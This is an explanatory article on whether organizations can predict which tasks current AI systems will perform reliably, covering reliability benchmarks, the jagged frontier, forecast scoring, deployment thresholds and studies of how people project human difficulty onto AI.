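# Can organizations predict which tasks current AI will perform reliably?

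## What an organization predicts when it judges an AI use feasible

Companies, hospitals and public bodies that adopt artificial intelligence (AI) usually choose which tasks to give it before anyone has measured how well it does them. Each choice is a feasibility judgment, which is a decision before deployment about whether an AI system will do a given task well enough to use. The judgment rests on a prediction, even if nobody writes it down. Managers base that prediction on demonstrations, vendors' claims, published test scores and their own sense of what is difficult.

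Handling an insurance claim takes several steps, and an insurer can choose which ones to give to AI. In July 2025 the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle small, frequent claims for food that spoils when a storm cuts the power. It uses agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them take many steps and use tools. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* says that one agent checks that the policy covers the loss, another confirms the weather, and others look for fraud and work out the amount. A person then decides whether to pay. The American insurer Travelers started with phone calls instead. Insurance Journal's *AI Claim Assistant Now Taking Auto Damage Claims Calls at Travelers* (2026) reports that its AI assistant takes calls from customers filing claims for car damage. An insurer planning its own system could hand over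 the calls, the coverage check, the fraud check, the payout amount or the payment decision, and it has to predict which of these a current system would do well.

### Four questions in one

A manager who asks whether AI "can do" the coverage check may be asking whether the system can ever get it right, whether it gets it right reliably, whether using it pays after the cost of checking, or whether staff and customers will use it.

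AI models can often complete a task once without being able to complete it reliably. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 507 simulated business tasks, 100 of them in auto insurance, and had 18 models attempt each task 20 times. The model talks to a simulated customer and works in the firm's software, and it passes only if the records end up correct with no unwanted changes. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks, so a vendor could have filmed a successful demonstration of any of these, but it succeeded on all 20 attempts on only 10.93%.

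Claude Opus 5 had the highest success rate on single attempts, at 66.50%, and completed 47.53% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had carried the same 66.5% chance of success on each independent attempt, the model would have completed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. Instead, it never failed on nearly half the tasks and succeeded in roughly 36% of attempts on the rest. A firm that knew only the average would expect the model to fail a third of the time on any task. If the firm could tell the two groups apart beforehand, it would have a dependable tool for about half the work.

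Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at a task over repeated runs and ordinary variations. The variations can be trivial. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the example of one customer writing "end my plan" and another writing "cancel my subscription". They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Their definition of reliability also includes how severe the failures are and whether the agent's confidence helps predict them.

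Whether a system is worth using depends on how much work it takes people to catch its errors. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To meet a 76% accuracy target, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. GPT-5.4 would thus require about a third more review than Sonnet 5, despite their nearly equal accuracy when working alone.

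Widespread adoption of an AI tool doesn't show that it is reliable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review the output before it takes effect. In an Insurance Times survey of 250 professionals in the third quarter of 2025, 38% were using AI in the claims process and another 38% were testing it. These figures reflect insurers' choices, which may be mistaken.

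When an organization judges an AI use feasible, it predicts how reliably the system will perform the task. The natural measure for this prediction is the success probability, the chance that a given system completes a given task correctly.

### The jagged frontier

That probability is harder to estimate because AI abilities don't go together the way human ones do. A claims handler who can interpret an exclusion clause can surely read the date on the form. Expecting the same of AI is human projection, the assumption that what is hard or easy for people is hard or easy for AI. This assumption fails because the boundary of AI ability is uneven, so AI can do some tasks but not others that look equally hard to people. This uneven boundary is called the jagged frontier, a term from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with management consultants who used GPT-4 in 2023.

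Skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at another that looks similar. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right about half the time. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a hypothetical case to show how this can make a better model worse in use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Users soon learn to give the first model only arithmetic. They conclude that the second is good at mathematics, give it all three subjects, and get more wrong answers than they would from the first.

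A model's average score can understate how often users run into its weak spots. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge. The pylons are the things a model knows, and the planks between them sag more when the pylons are farther apart. If spans of 2 and 8 meters alternate, the average span is 5 meters. But a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. The bridge is theoretical and proves nothing about any real system, but it shows how headline scores could rise for years while users kept encountering surprising failures.

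The frontier has moved since 2023. Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consulting study, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged its abilities still jagged, though no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations. When asked to recreate a famously hard literature course, the model produced a first version that had no major factual mistakes but was "accurate and joyless", and it did not detect the problem. This was one user's trial, but if it is typical, the old rules of thumb about what AI gets wrong are becoming less useful, because the remaining gaps are harder to describe.

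No one can yet work out from a system's design which tasks it will perform reliably. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports training small networks on an artificial task whose hidden intermediate steps the researchers knew exactly. The networks learned those steps unevenly, which explained part of their failures. Researchers rarely know what the intermediate steps are in a large commercial model, so organizations have to predict its performance without that knowledge.

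### How to score a prediction

Suppose a firm collects 200 proposed uses of AI, 60 of which would prove reliable enough if tried. The base rate, the share of cases that succeed, is 30%. Before any trial, forecasters estimate the probability that each proposal will prove reliable.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 80% of the proposals given an 80% chance of success will succeed. Discrimination is the ability to rank proposals that will succeed above proposals that will fail. Its usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the forecaster gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

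Two further scores combine these qualities, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Log loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what then happened. Someone who always answers 50% has a log loss of ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the outcomes, so a forecaster with a higher log loss would have done better by always answering 50%. Log loss heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong. If a use fails, a forecast of 99% success scores 4.6, and a forecast of 100% scores infinity.

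Three imaginary forecasters of the 200 proposals show how far the measures can diverge.

| Forecast | Calibrated? | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for every use | No | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 30% for every use | Yes | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 99% for the 60 reliable uses, 90% for the other 140 | No | 1.0 | 0.57 | 1.61 |

The forecaster who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives the firm no reason to pick one proposal over another. Weather forecasters have long faced this problem. Zhu and Ebert describe how to split the Brier score into a calibration error (which meteorologists, confusingly, call "reliability"), a term for how well the forecasts separate different situations, and a term that depends only on the base rate. For the 30% forecaster, the first two terms are zero, so the whole score of 0.21 comes from the base rate.

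The last forecaster in the table ranks every proposal correctly but is wildly overconfident. A firm that approved everything it rated above 80% would approve all 200 proposals. Milder overconfidence occurs in practice. Vafa and colleagues had GPT-4 predict whether people would change their beliefs about a language model after seeing one of its answers, which is a prediction about people rather than about AI success. GPT-4 reached an AUC of 0.64 with a log loss of 0.79. A simple baseline that used only whether the answer was correct ranked worse, with an AUC of 0.60, but had a better log loss of 0.67.

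Overconfidence is the easier of the two defects to fix. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) discusses a family of statistical classifiers that tend to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, and recommends using past outcomes to find a cutoff that works. A cutoff of 95% separates the proposals perfectly for the overconfident forecaster above, but no cutoff can separate them for the forecaster who gives every proposal 30%.

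### The deployment threshold

How high does the success probability have to be? Take as the baseline that staff go on doing the step. Let a success by the AI system gain the firm 1 unit relative to that baseline, and let an error cost *c* units. With success probability *p*, the average result of using the system is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*,

which is zero or more when *p* ≥ *c*/(1 + *c*). This is the deployment threshold, the lowest success probability at which using the system is worth the risk of error. If an error costs as much as a success gains, the threshold is 50%. At *c* = 9 it is 90%, at *c* = 19 it is 95%, and at *c* = 99 it is 99%.

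The costs and benefits are easy to miscount. Elkan criticizes a well-known set of lending data whose cost table assigns the bank a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The two costs should be equal, because a refusal leaves the bank with the same cash either way. The insurer would make a similar mistake if it counted the saving from automation as a gain when it uses the system and again as a loss when it does not. At *c* = 19, that would lower the threshold from 95% to about 90%.

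In an invented example of the coverage check, staff time costs $5 a claim and a wrong answer that reaches the customer leaves the insurer $95 worse off, so *c* is 19. A system that is right 90% of the time then loses $5 a claim on average. Suppose the insurer adds a reviewer who costs $3 a claim and catches every mistake, which staff then correct for the usual $5. A correct answer now gains $2 and an error costs $3, so the threshold drops from 95% to 60%, and the same system gains $1.50 a claim. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Real reviewers miss some mistakes, and the threshold rises with the share they miss.

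High thresholds also require very accurate forecasts. If someone estimates that the unreviewed system handles 95% of claims correctly and it actually handles 85%, the insurer expects to break even but loses $10 a claim.

### Base rates and the errors nobody sees

Suppose a panel of experienced managers votes on each of the 200 proposals. It approves 48 of the 60 reliable uses (80%) and 42 of the 140 unreliable ones (30%), so only 53% of its 90 approvals are reliable. The panel's votes still have an AUC of 0.75, well above chance. So many approvals are wrong because unreliable proposals outnumber reliable ones by more than two to one, and approving 30% of the larger group produces almost as many approvals as approving 80% of the smaller one.

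If 120 of the 200 proposals were reliable, 80% of the same panel's approvals would be sound; if only 20 were, 23% would be. Elkan gives a general formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another. It holds only if the share of reliable proposals has changed but reliable and unreliable proposals each look the way they did before. A new generation of models can break that condition as well as raise the base rate, so a panel's past record is a shaky guide to its next round of votes.

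Complaints, rework or canceled projects will expose the 42 bad approvals. But the panel also rejected 12 uses that would have worked, and nobody will observe those, so a record of only approved projects is skewed. A stricter panel that approved 40% of the reliable uses and 5% of the rest would approve 24 good uses and 7 bad ones. Its record would look far better than the first panel's, with 77% of its approvals sound, even though it rejected 36 good uses instead of 12. A firm can't learn how many good uses its panel rejected unless it tries some of the rejected ones. Gans describes a related "abstention trap" in a model of users who learn from experience where a tool works.

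## Surveys and quizzes that ask people where AI will succeed

A firm never learns how the uses of AI it rejected would have turned out, so it can't fully score its own judgments. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking people which test questions an AI model will answer correctly, then running the model on all of them. They can then check every prediction, including the predictions of failure.

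Opinion polls don't check people's answers against how AI performs. When YouGov (2026) polled 1,110 US adults in July 2026, 44% said AI is better than people at answering questions that need factual knowledge, and 18% said it is worse. For questions that need creativity, 25% said AI is better and 37% said it is worse. Nobody can mark these answers right or wrong, because they concern AI in general and not a particular system doing a particular task.

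In studies that do score people, participants either predict whether the AI will succeed before seeing its answer, or see the answer and judge whether it is right. A manager has to make the first kind of judgment when deciding whether a use is feasible, and an employee makes the second when reviewing the system's output after the firm has adopted it.

### What people infer from a single answer

Vafa and colleagues ran the largest survey of predictions about where AI will succeed, collecting 18,972 predictions through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, 57 on academic and professional subjects and 22 meant to be hard for language models. Each respondent read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly, then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate.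 The survey did not name the model.

A respondent starts with a belief *b*(*x* | *f*) about how model *f* will do on question *x*. After seeing the model's answer to another question, *x′*, the respondent has a belief *b*(*x* | *x′*, *f*). Vafa and colleagues call the second belief the human generalization function, because it describes how people generalize from what they have seen a model do to what they have not. The revision is the difference between the two beliefs.

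For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people made no revision, so the researchers ran the survey in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and they used more of those pairs in the next stage. The final collection therefore contains far more revisions than a random sample would.

BERT learned to predict whether most respondents would revise their beliefs, with an AUC of 0.81 on 492 held-out pairs of questions. Across 10,000 random pairs, the average predicted chance of a revision was 0.46 after a wrong answer to the first question and 0.32 after a correct one, so errors change beliefs more than successes do. One respondent explained a revision by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

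That inference works well for people. Someone who fails an easy chemistry question will probably fail a hard one, while someone who passes the easy one may or may not pass the hard one. Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of whether it works equally well for AI, using high-school chemistry questions and short logic puzzles. Some of the answers came from people and some from AI. Respondents did not know which were which, so they presumably reasoned the same way about both, but their predictions fit the results better when the answers came from people. This is direct evidence that human projection leads to errors, but the test covered only two kinds of question, and just 15 people supplied the human answers. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), the co-author Ashesh Rambachan attributes the difference to models' lack of humanlike "patterns of expertise".

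*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a related argument. An exam can test a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand it in a limited number of familiar ways, and the questions catch those. A model that misunderstands it in some other way can pass the exam and still be unable to use the concept. The researchers found many such cases, even in models with high benchmark scores. When a system defines a policy exclusion perfectly, a manager therefore learns less about how it will handle claims than if a job applicant had given the same definition.

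### How a better model can do worse

These habits matter because people use their beliefs to choose a model's tasks. Vafa and colleagues measure a model's performance on the tasks people choose for it as

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of the model's work that consists of question *x*, and *t* is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if not. An ordinary benchmark gives every model the same mix of questions. On a fixed mix, a model that gets everything right that its rival gets right, and perhaps more, can never score lower. But *h* can differ between models, and then it can.

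The proof uses two questions. Suppose the better model fails one question, *z*, and the worse model correctly answers another, *z′*. If people give the better model only *z* and the worse model only *z′*, the better model scores 0 and the worse one scores 1. This shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is likely, since people wouldn't choose tasks this way.

The calculus example in the previous section is more realistic. Suppose there are 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Users give the arithmetic-only model just the arithmetic questions, and it gets all 100 right. They give the better model all 300, and it gets 200 right because it can't do single-variable calculus. The better model's accuracy is therefore 67%, compared with 100% for the weaker model.

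But the better model also produced 100 more correct answers. If a correct answer gains 1 unit and an error loses *c* units, the weaker model is worth 100 units and the better one 200 − 100*c*. In this example, users are worse off with the better model only if an error loses more than a correct answer gains.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models. Their score for each prediction is

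*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not, *b* is the person's belief that it will, and *α* is the weight on errors. They then rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. As with the error cost *c* earlier, a weight of 99 corresponds to a deployment threshold of 99%. These are the scores for five of the eight models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
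|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scores best of the eight models at the 50% threshold and worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models too widely when errors have serious consequences.

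The table only weakly supports that conclusion. GPT-4 still leads at the 90% threshold. At 99%, all eight models score within 0.013 of each other, and the researchers estimated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the order could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's lead at the 50% threshold doesn't show much about people's insight either. Someone who gave every question a 62% chance of being answered correctly, whatever the model, would score 0.57 with a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.48 with one that is right 40% of the time.

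The beliefs in the table are also simulated, not predictions that respondents made about GPT-4 specifically. The researchers used BERT to estimate whether a typical respondent would revise a belief, and filled in the revised belief from survey averages. Real users usually know which model they have, and this affects what they expect. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave 162 people one of six GPT or Claude models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first read a description that was sometimes of a stronger or weaker model. Before using the model, those who had read about a stronger one rated its intelligence 5.46 out of 7, and those who had read about a weaker one rated it 4.79. The quality of their work depended only on which model they actually used.

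One sturdier result in the table is that simulated respondents gave the questions a model got wrong, on average, a little over a 60% chance of success, whether the model was weak or strong. This follows from the score of about 0.38 at the 99% threshold, where errors carry so much weight that the score nearly equals respondents' average doubt about the questions the model gets wrong. All eight models date from 2023 or earlier, so a current model would fail far fewer of these questions. The survey can't show whether people would be better at picking out the ones it still fails.

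### A quiz about GPT-4

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) asked people for their predictions directly, whereas the survey's predictions relevant to deployment came from a simulation. Before seeing GPT-4's answer to a question, visitors to the website of computer scientist Nicholas Carlini entered the probability that it would be correct. The 28 questions included ones about the capital of France, a restaurant bill and the best move in a game of tic-tac-toe.

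Each player's results page on Carlini's website shows the other players' average log loss on every question. On one such page, the averages for 26 of the 28 questions were worse than the 0.69 a player would score by always answering 50%. The exceptions were questions on the capital of France (0.12) and integration by parts (0.56). The mean across all 28 was 1.40, the log loss from giving the actual outcome about a 25% chance. A second player's page has nearly identical averages.

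A few very confident wrong answers can make the average loss worse than a coin flip's, so these averages don't prove that most players did worse than a coin flip. The largest loss on the page is 6.91, the penalty for giving a 99.9% chance to something that doesn't happen. Suppose that on some question 80% of players give the correct outcome a 90% chance, while the other 20% are 99.9% sure of the wrong one. The average loss is then 1.47, although four in five players made a good forecast. The averages therefore show that overconfidence raised the loss, but not how common it was. They also don't show whether players could rank the questions by how likely GPT-4 was to succeed. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) cites the quiz as evidence that people predict GPT-4 "only marginally better than chance", which is compatible with a log loss worse than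 a coin flip's.

The players were volunteers who read a computer scientist's website, and they are unlikely to resemble the staff of an insurer or hospital. They may have known more about AI than most people, or been more willing to gamble on extreme answers. The questions were unusual too. Carlini invited players to submit more questions that "reveal surprising capabilities or weaknesses in GPT-4". If the original 28 met the same standard, players faced a harder test than a manager predicting performance on routine work. Carlini also warns that the quiz covers GPT-4 as it was at launch and that newer models probably behave very differently.

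### Do models fail where people expect difficulty?

People who have never seen a model attempt a task can still guess whether it will succeed by asking how hard the task would be for a person. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They asked people to predict how likely an average person would be to fail various questions, and used the replies to rate every question's difficulty from 0 to 100. They then ran 32 models from 2020 to 2023 on five kinds of task: addition, anagrams, geography, science questions, and everyday jobs such as reformatting data or changing a schedule.

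Every model became less accurate as questions got harder by the standard of expected human difficulty, so a manager who ranked tasks this way would have done better than chance. But the models also got easy questions wrong. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. Science questions were the only type that GPT-4 almost always got right across a range of difficulty, from easy to medium.

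An organization with a 95% threshold needs to know the range of claims on which a system meets it. Knowing that the system fails less often on easy claims than on hard ones is little help if the system still fails on a fifth of the easy ones.

Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Later studies of such models compare their performance with human difficulty scores, but mostly do not ask people to predict it. *The Shared Word* (2026) grouped Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human attempts were correct. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 78.1% of the puzzles that people got right all three times and 31.8% of those that people missed all three times. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its maximum setting, solved 95.3% and 72.5%, respectively.

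The newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is close to reliable on puzzles that people find easy, failing on 4.7% of the easiest group. It failed on 27.5% of the hardest group, so anyone who assumed that it would fail where people fail would have been wrong about nearly three-quarters of those puzzles, although there were only 43. The researchers inspected them and could not find a single cause for its success. The difficulty of a puzzle for people still helped predict failure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed almost six times as often on the hardest group as on the easiest, compared with about three times as often for GPT-4o.

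How well human difficulty predicts a model's performance also depends on the kind of task. *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025) compares models that handle both text and images with people on the same reasoning questions. The models' accuracy fell steadily on text questions as the questions got harder for people, but stayed roughly level on visual puzzles. An organization could therefore have used human difficulty to make a fair guess about how a model of that period would handle written questions, but not visual puzzles.

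There is better evidence for surprising successes than for surprising failures. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports 86% accuracy on problems that only 18% of people solved, a statistically significant difference. It also presents 29% accuracy, where 46% of people succeeded, as an unexpected weakness, but that difference is not significant. The two model scores correspond to 6/7 and 2/7, which suggests that each rests on very few answers. Leading models did fail at some easy tasks that year. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) gives counting the characters in a word as an example.

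Longer reasoning may weaken the link between human difficulty and a model's failures. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, got more questions right when it reasoned for longer before answering. But the length of its reasoning came to reflect how hard a problem was for people more than how likely the model was to fail. A user who took long reasoning as a warning sign would then often doubt correct answers. The paper predicts that human difficulty ratings will become a poorer guide to a model's failures as models improve, though its evidence on this point comes from one model.

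### Judging an answer that is already visible

Someone who can see a model's answer has more information than someone predicting beforehand whether the model will succeed. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much seeing the answer helps people who lack specialist knowledge. Participants read a question and an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right.

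The researchers compared these estimates with the models' own confidence. For multiple-choice questions, that was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For short answers, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.59 to 0.60 for the readers' estimates. The readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. The models answered only 50% to 63% of these correctly, because the researchers had chosen many on which the models were unsure.

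Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at judging which answers were correct. The average AUC was 0.54 when an answer came with a long explanation and 0.57 when it came with only a phrase such as "I am not sure". The phrases did shift people's confidence in the right direction. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's confidence, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. Readers can use a model's uncertainty when it is shown to them, but they can't infer it from fluent prose.

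In a second survey, Zhou and colleagues showed people answers to check. Participants often accepted wrong answers as right, even on questions they could see were hard. The exceptions, where they rarely did so, were easy additions and anagrams across a wider range of difficulty, both of which are simple to verify.

Newer models give longer explanations. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether these help people judge if a model's answer is correct. The researchers showed high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants were paid a bonus for each correct judgment. Those who saw only the answer judged 54% of cases correctly, and the best groups reached 60%.

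Palod and colleagues found that participants shown only the model's answer accepted 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones. Those who also saw its full reasoning accepted 76% of right answers and 55% of wrong ones, so most of the added trust went to right answers. This result is somewhat more favorable than the paper's conclusion that the reasoning persuades people without informing them. An explanation that argued only for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58%, while arguments for and against it lowered acceptance to 47%, the only clear reduction. Each group had about 25 people, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

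Reviewers who miss this many errors can cost more than they save. In the earlier coverage-check example, a $3 review that caught every mistake lowered the insurer's threshold from 95% to 60%. Suppose instead that the reviewers accepted 53% of wrong answers, as the participants who saw only the answer did. Even if they never rejected a correct answer, the threshold would be about 96%, higher than with no review at all. Experienced claims staff should catch more errors than high-school graduates given hard entrance-exam problems, but an insurer that relies on them has to predict their error rate as well as the system's.

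## Whether experience corrects people's expectations of AI

A firm can revise its first guess about an AI system after using it and watching it succeed and fail. How much this helps depends on which results people see and what they conclude from them.

### One ability and one scale of difficulty

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) explains how judging AI as if it were human would shape people's conclusions about it. People usually assume that a single ability determines how well a colleague does across a field. On this assumption, an able person does better than a weak one on every task, and both do worse as tasks get harder.

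Suppose an able person solves 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak person solves 90% and 20%. An observer who initially thinks a stranger is equally likely to be able or weak would reason as follows.

| The stranger's result | Chance if able | Chance if weak | New belief that the stranger is able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails an easy problem | 1% | 10% | 9% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 80% | 33% |
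| Solves an easy problem | 99% | 90% | 52% |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 20% | 75% |

Failing an easy problem is strong evidence of weakness, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of ability. Solving an easy problem or failing a hard one is less informative.

Projection comes in when the observer uses the same scale of difficulty for AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person expects a task to have for AI as

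*λd*ₕ + (1 − *λ*)*d*ₐ,

where *d*ₕ is the task's difficulty for people, *d*ₐ is its actual difficulty for the AI, and *λ* is the degree of projection. At *λ* = 0 the person sees the AI's difficulties as they are, and at *λ* = 1 the person assumes they are the same as a human's.

Now suppose that human difficulty does not affect AI success, so a good system solves 90% of problems of every kind and a poor one solves 70%. An observer who is 50% confident that a system is good should drop to 25% after any failure. An observer who projects human difficulty onto AI would drop to 9% if the failure was on a problem that people find easy. After a success on a problem that people find hard, this observer would rise from 50% to 75%, when only 56% is justified.

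### Predictions about 414 mathematics problems

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this account with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's human difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered each problem once and got 82% right, compared with 67% for people. Its success was uncorrelated with human difficulty, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level, including the easiest.

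The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's performance and 222 to predict that of a randomly chosen person. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, predictions were 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT. The average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right, but participants wrongly expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder. They gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest, though its actual success rate was roughly the same across difficulty levels.

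Participants may have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is good at mathematics, which would explain the gentler slope of their predictions for it. That slope was 0.32, close to the 0.35 found when the most optimistic tenth of participants made predictions about people. The gentler slope therefore doesn't necessarily mean that participants only partly believed ChatGPT shared human difficulties.

Participants also revised their predictions as the table implies. After seeing one of ChatGPT's answers, they raised their prediction for another problem more if it had solved something hard, and lowered it more if it had failed something easy. Raux (2023), in *Human learning about AI performance*, had registered these hypotheses before the experiment, so the researchers did not fit the theory to the results. Difficulty had a larger effect after a success, when each extra 10 points added 1.6 points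 to the rise, than after a failure, when each extra 10 points reduced the fall by only 0.8 points.

People seem to project their preferences onto AI, as well as their sense of which tasks are difficult. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when acting on a person's behalf. Their average predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

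How much projection misleads people depends on the system. ChatGPT 3.5 was about equally accurate on these problems whether people found them easy or hard, which is about the worst case for projection. On the Dutch word puzzles described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol failed more often where people did, so someone who projected would have ranked the easy and hard groups correctly. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection an error, because a person who knows little about a system may have nothing better to go on. People may well keep projecting with systems after ChatGPT 3.5, but how much it misleads them has to be measured for each system.

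### Why adoption can become all or nothing

Projection could also distort what a firm learns from long use. Suppose a firm's staff succeed on 78% of easy tasks and 23% of hard ones, while an AI system succeeds on 66% of both. On ten easy and ten hard tasks, the firm would average 14.4 successes if it gave the AI only the hard ones, 13.2 if it gave the AI all of them, and 10.1 if it gave the AI none.

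Dreyfuss and Raux ask which of these arrangements would last if the firm projected fully and kept learning from its results. They look for a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which the firm's choice is best given its belief, and its belief is the one that best fits the results of that choice.

The best arrangement, with AI doing the hard tasks and staff doing the easy ones, doesn't last. The firm sees the AI succeed on 66% of the hard tasks, compared with 23% for its staff, and concludes that the AI is more capable overall. It therefore expects the AI to do better on easy tasks too and hands those over as well. The AI succeeds less often on them than the staff did, but the firm may not correct its mistake. It assumes a single level of ability explains all the results, so the AI's large lead on hard tasks can outweigh its smaller deficit on easy ones. Using no AI is always stable, because a firm that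 never tries it gets no evidence against its low opinion of the AI. If the technology improves gradually, a firm that reasons this way adopts it too late and then uses it for too many tasks.

In August 2024, the researchers gave participants nearly the same problem, with those success rates. Each participant made 60 decisions, half about grade-school problems and half about high-school ones. They assigned each problem to either a random person or the AI, then saw whether their pick succeeded. Finally, they chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a neutral "black box".

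With Morgan, 34% of participants gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% with the black box. The share who made the best choice, using the AI only for the hard problems, was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box. The black box also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in how many gave it every problem remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

These results don't support the extreme form of the theory, which rules out partial adoption. Even with Morgan, more than half of the participants found the best split. Some of those who gave the AI everything may have been unlucky rather than projecting. If a participant had divided the 30 easy problems evenly between people and the AI, the AI would have come out ahead by chance about one time in six, which is close to the 15% who chose full adoption with the black box.

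The improvement in choices is less certain than the fall in full adoption. In an earlier round with 309 people, the black box also reduced full adoption but did not increase the share who made the best choice. The researchers had not labeled the problems by school level in that round, and they think many participants misjudged which ones were hard for people. The rise from 55% to 73% comes from 117 people who saw those labels, which gave them a strong hint about how to sort the tasks that a manager choosing among real tasks may not have.

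### When an error looks unreasonable

Dreyfuss and Raux also studied Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on the website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, so its typical mistake is to give a good answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or advice on brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

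The researchers collected pairs of real errors like these. Parents had rated the two answers in each pair as equally useless, but one as a more reasonable misunderstanding. The researchers then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Everyone saw the same useful answers, and the groups differed only in how reasonable the useless answers were.

Trust fell 75% more after the unreasonable errors than after the reasonable ones. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 49% of people who had seen reasonable errors chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group (only about 15 people) and 1.3% of the second (about 6) used the chatbot.

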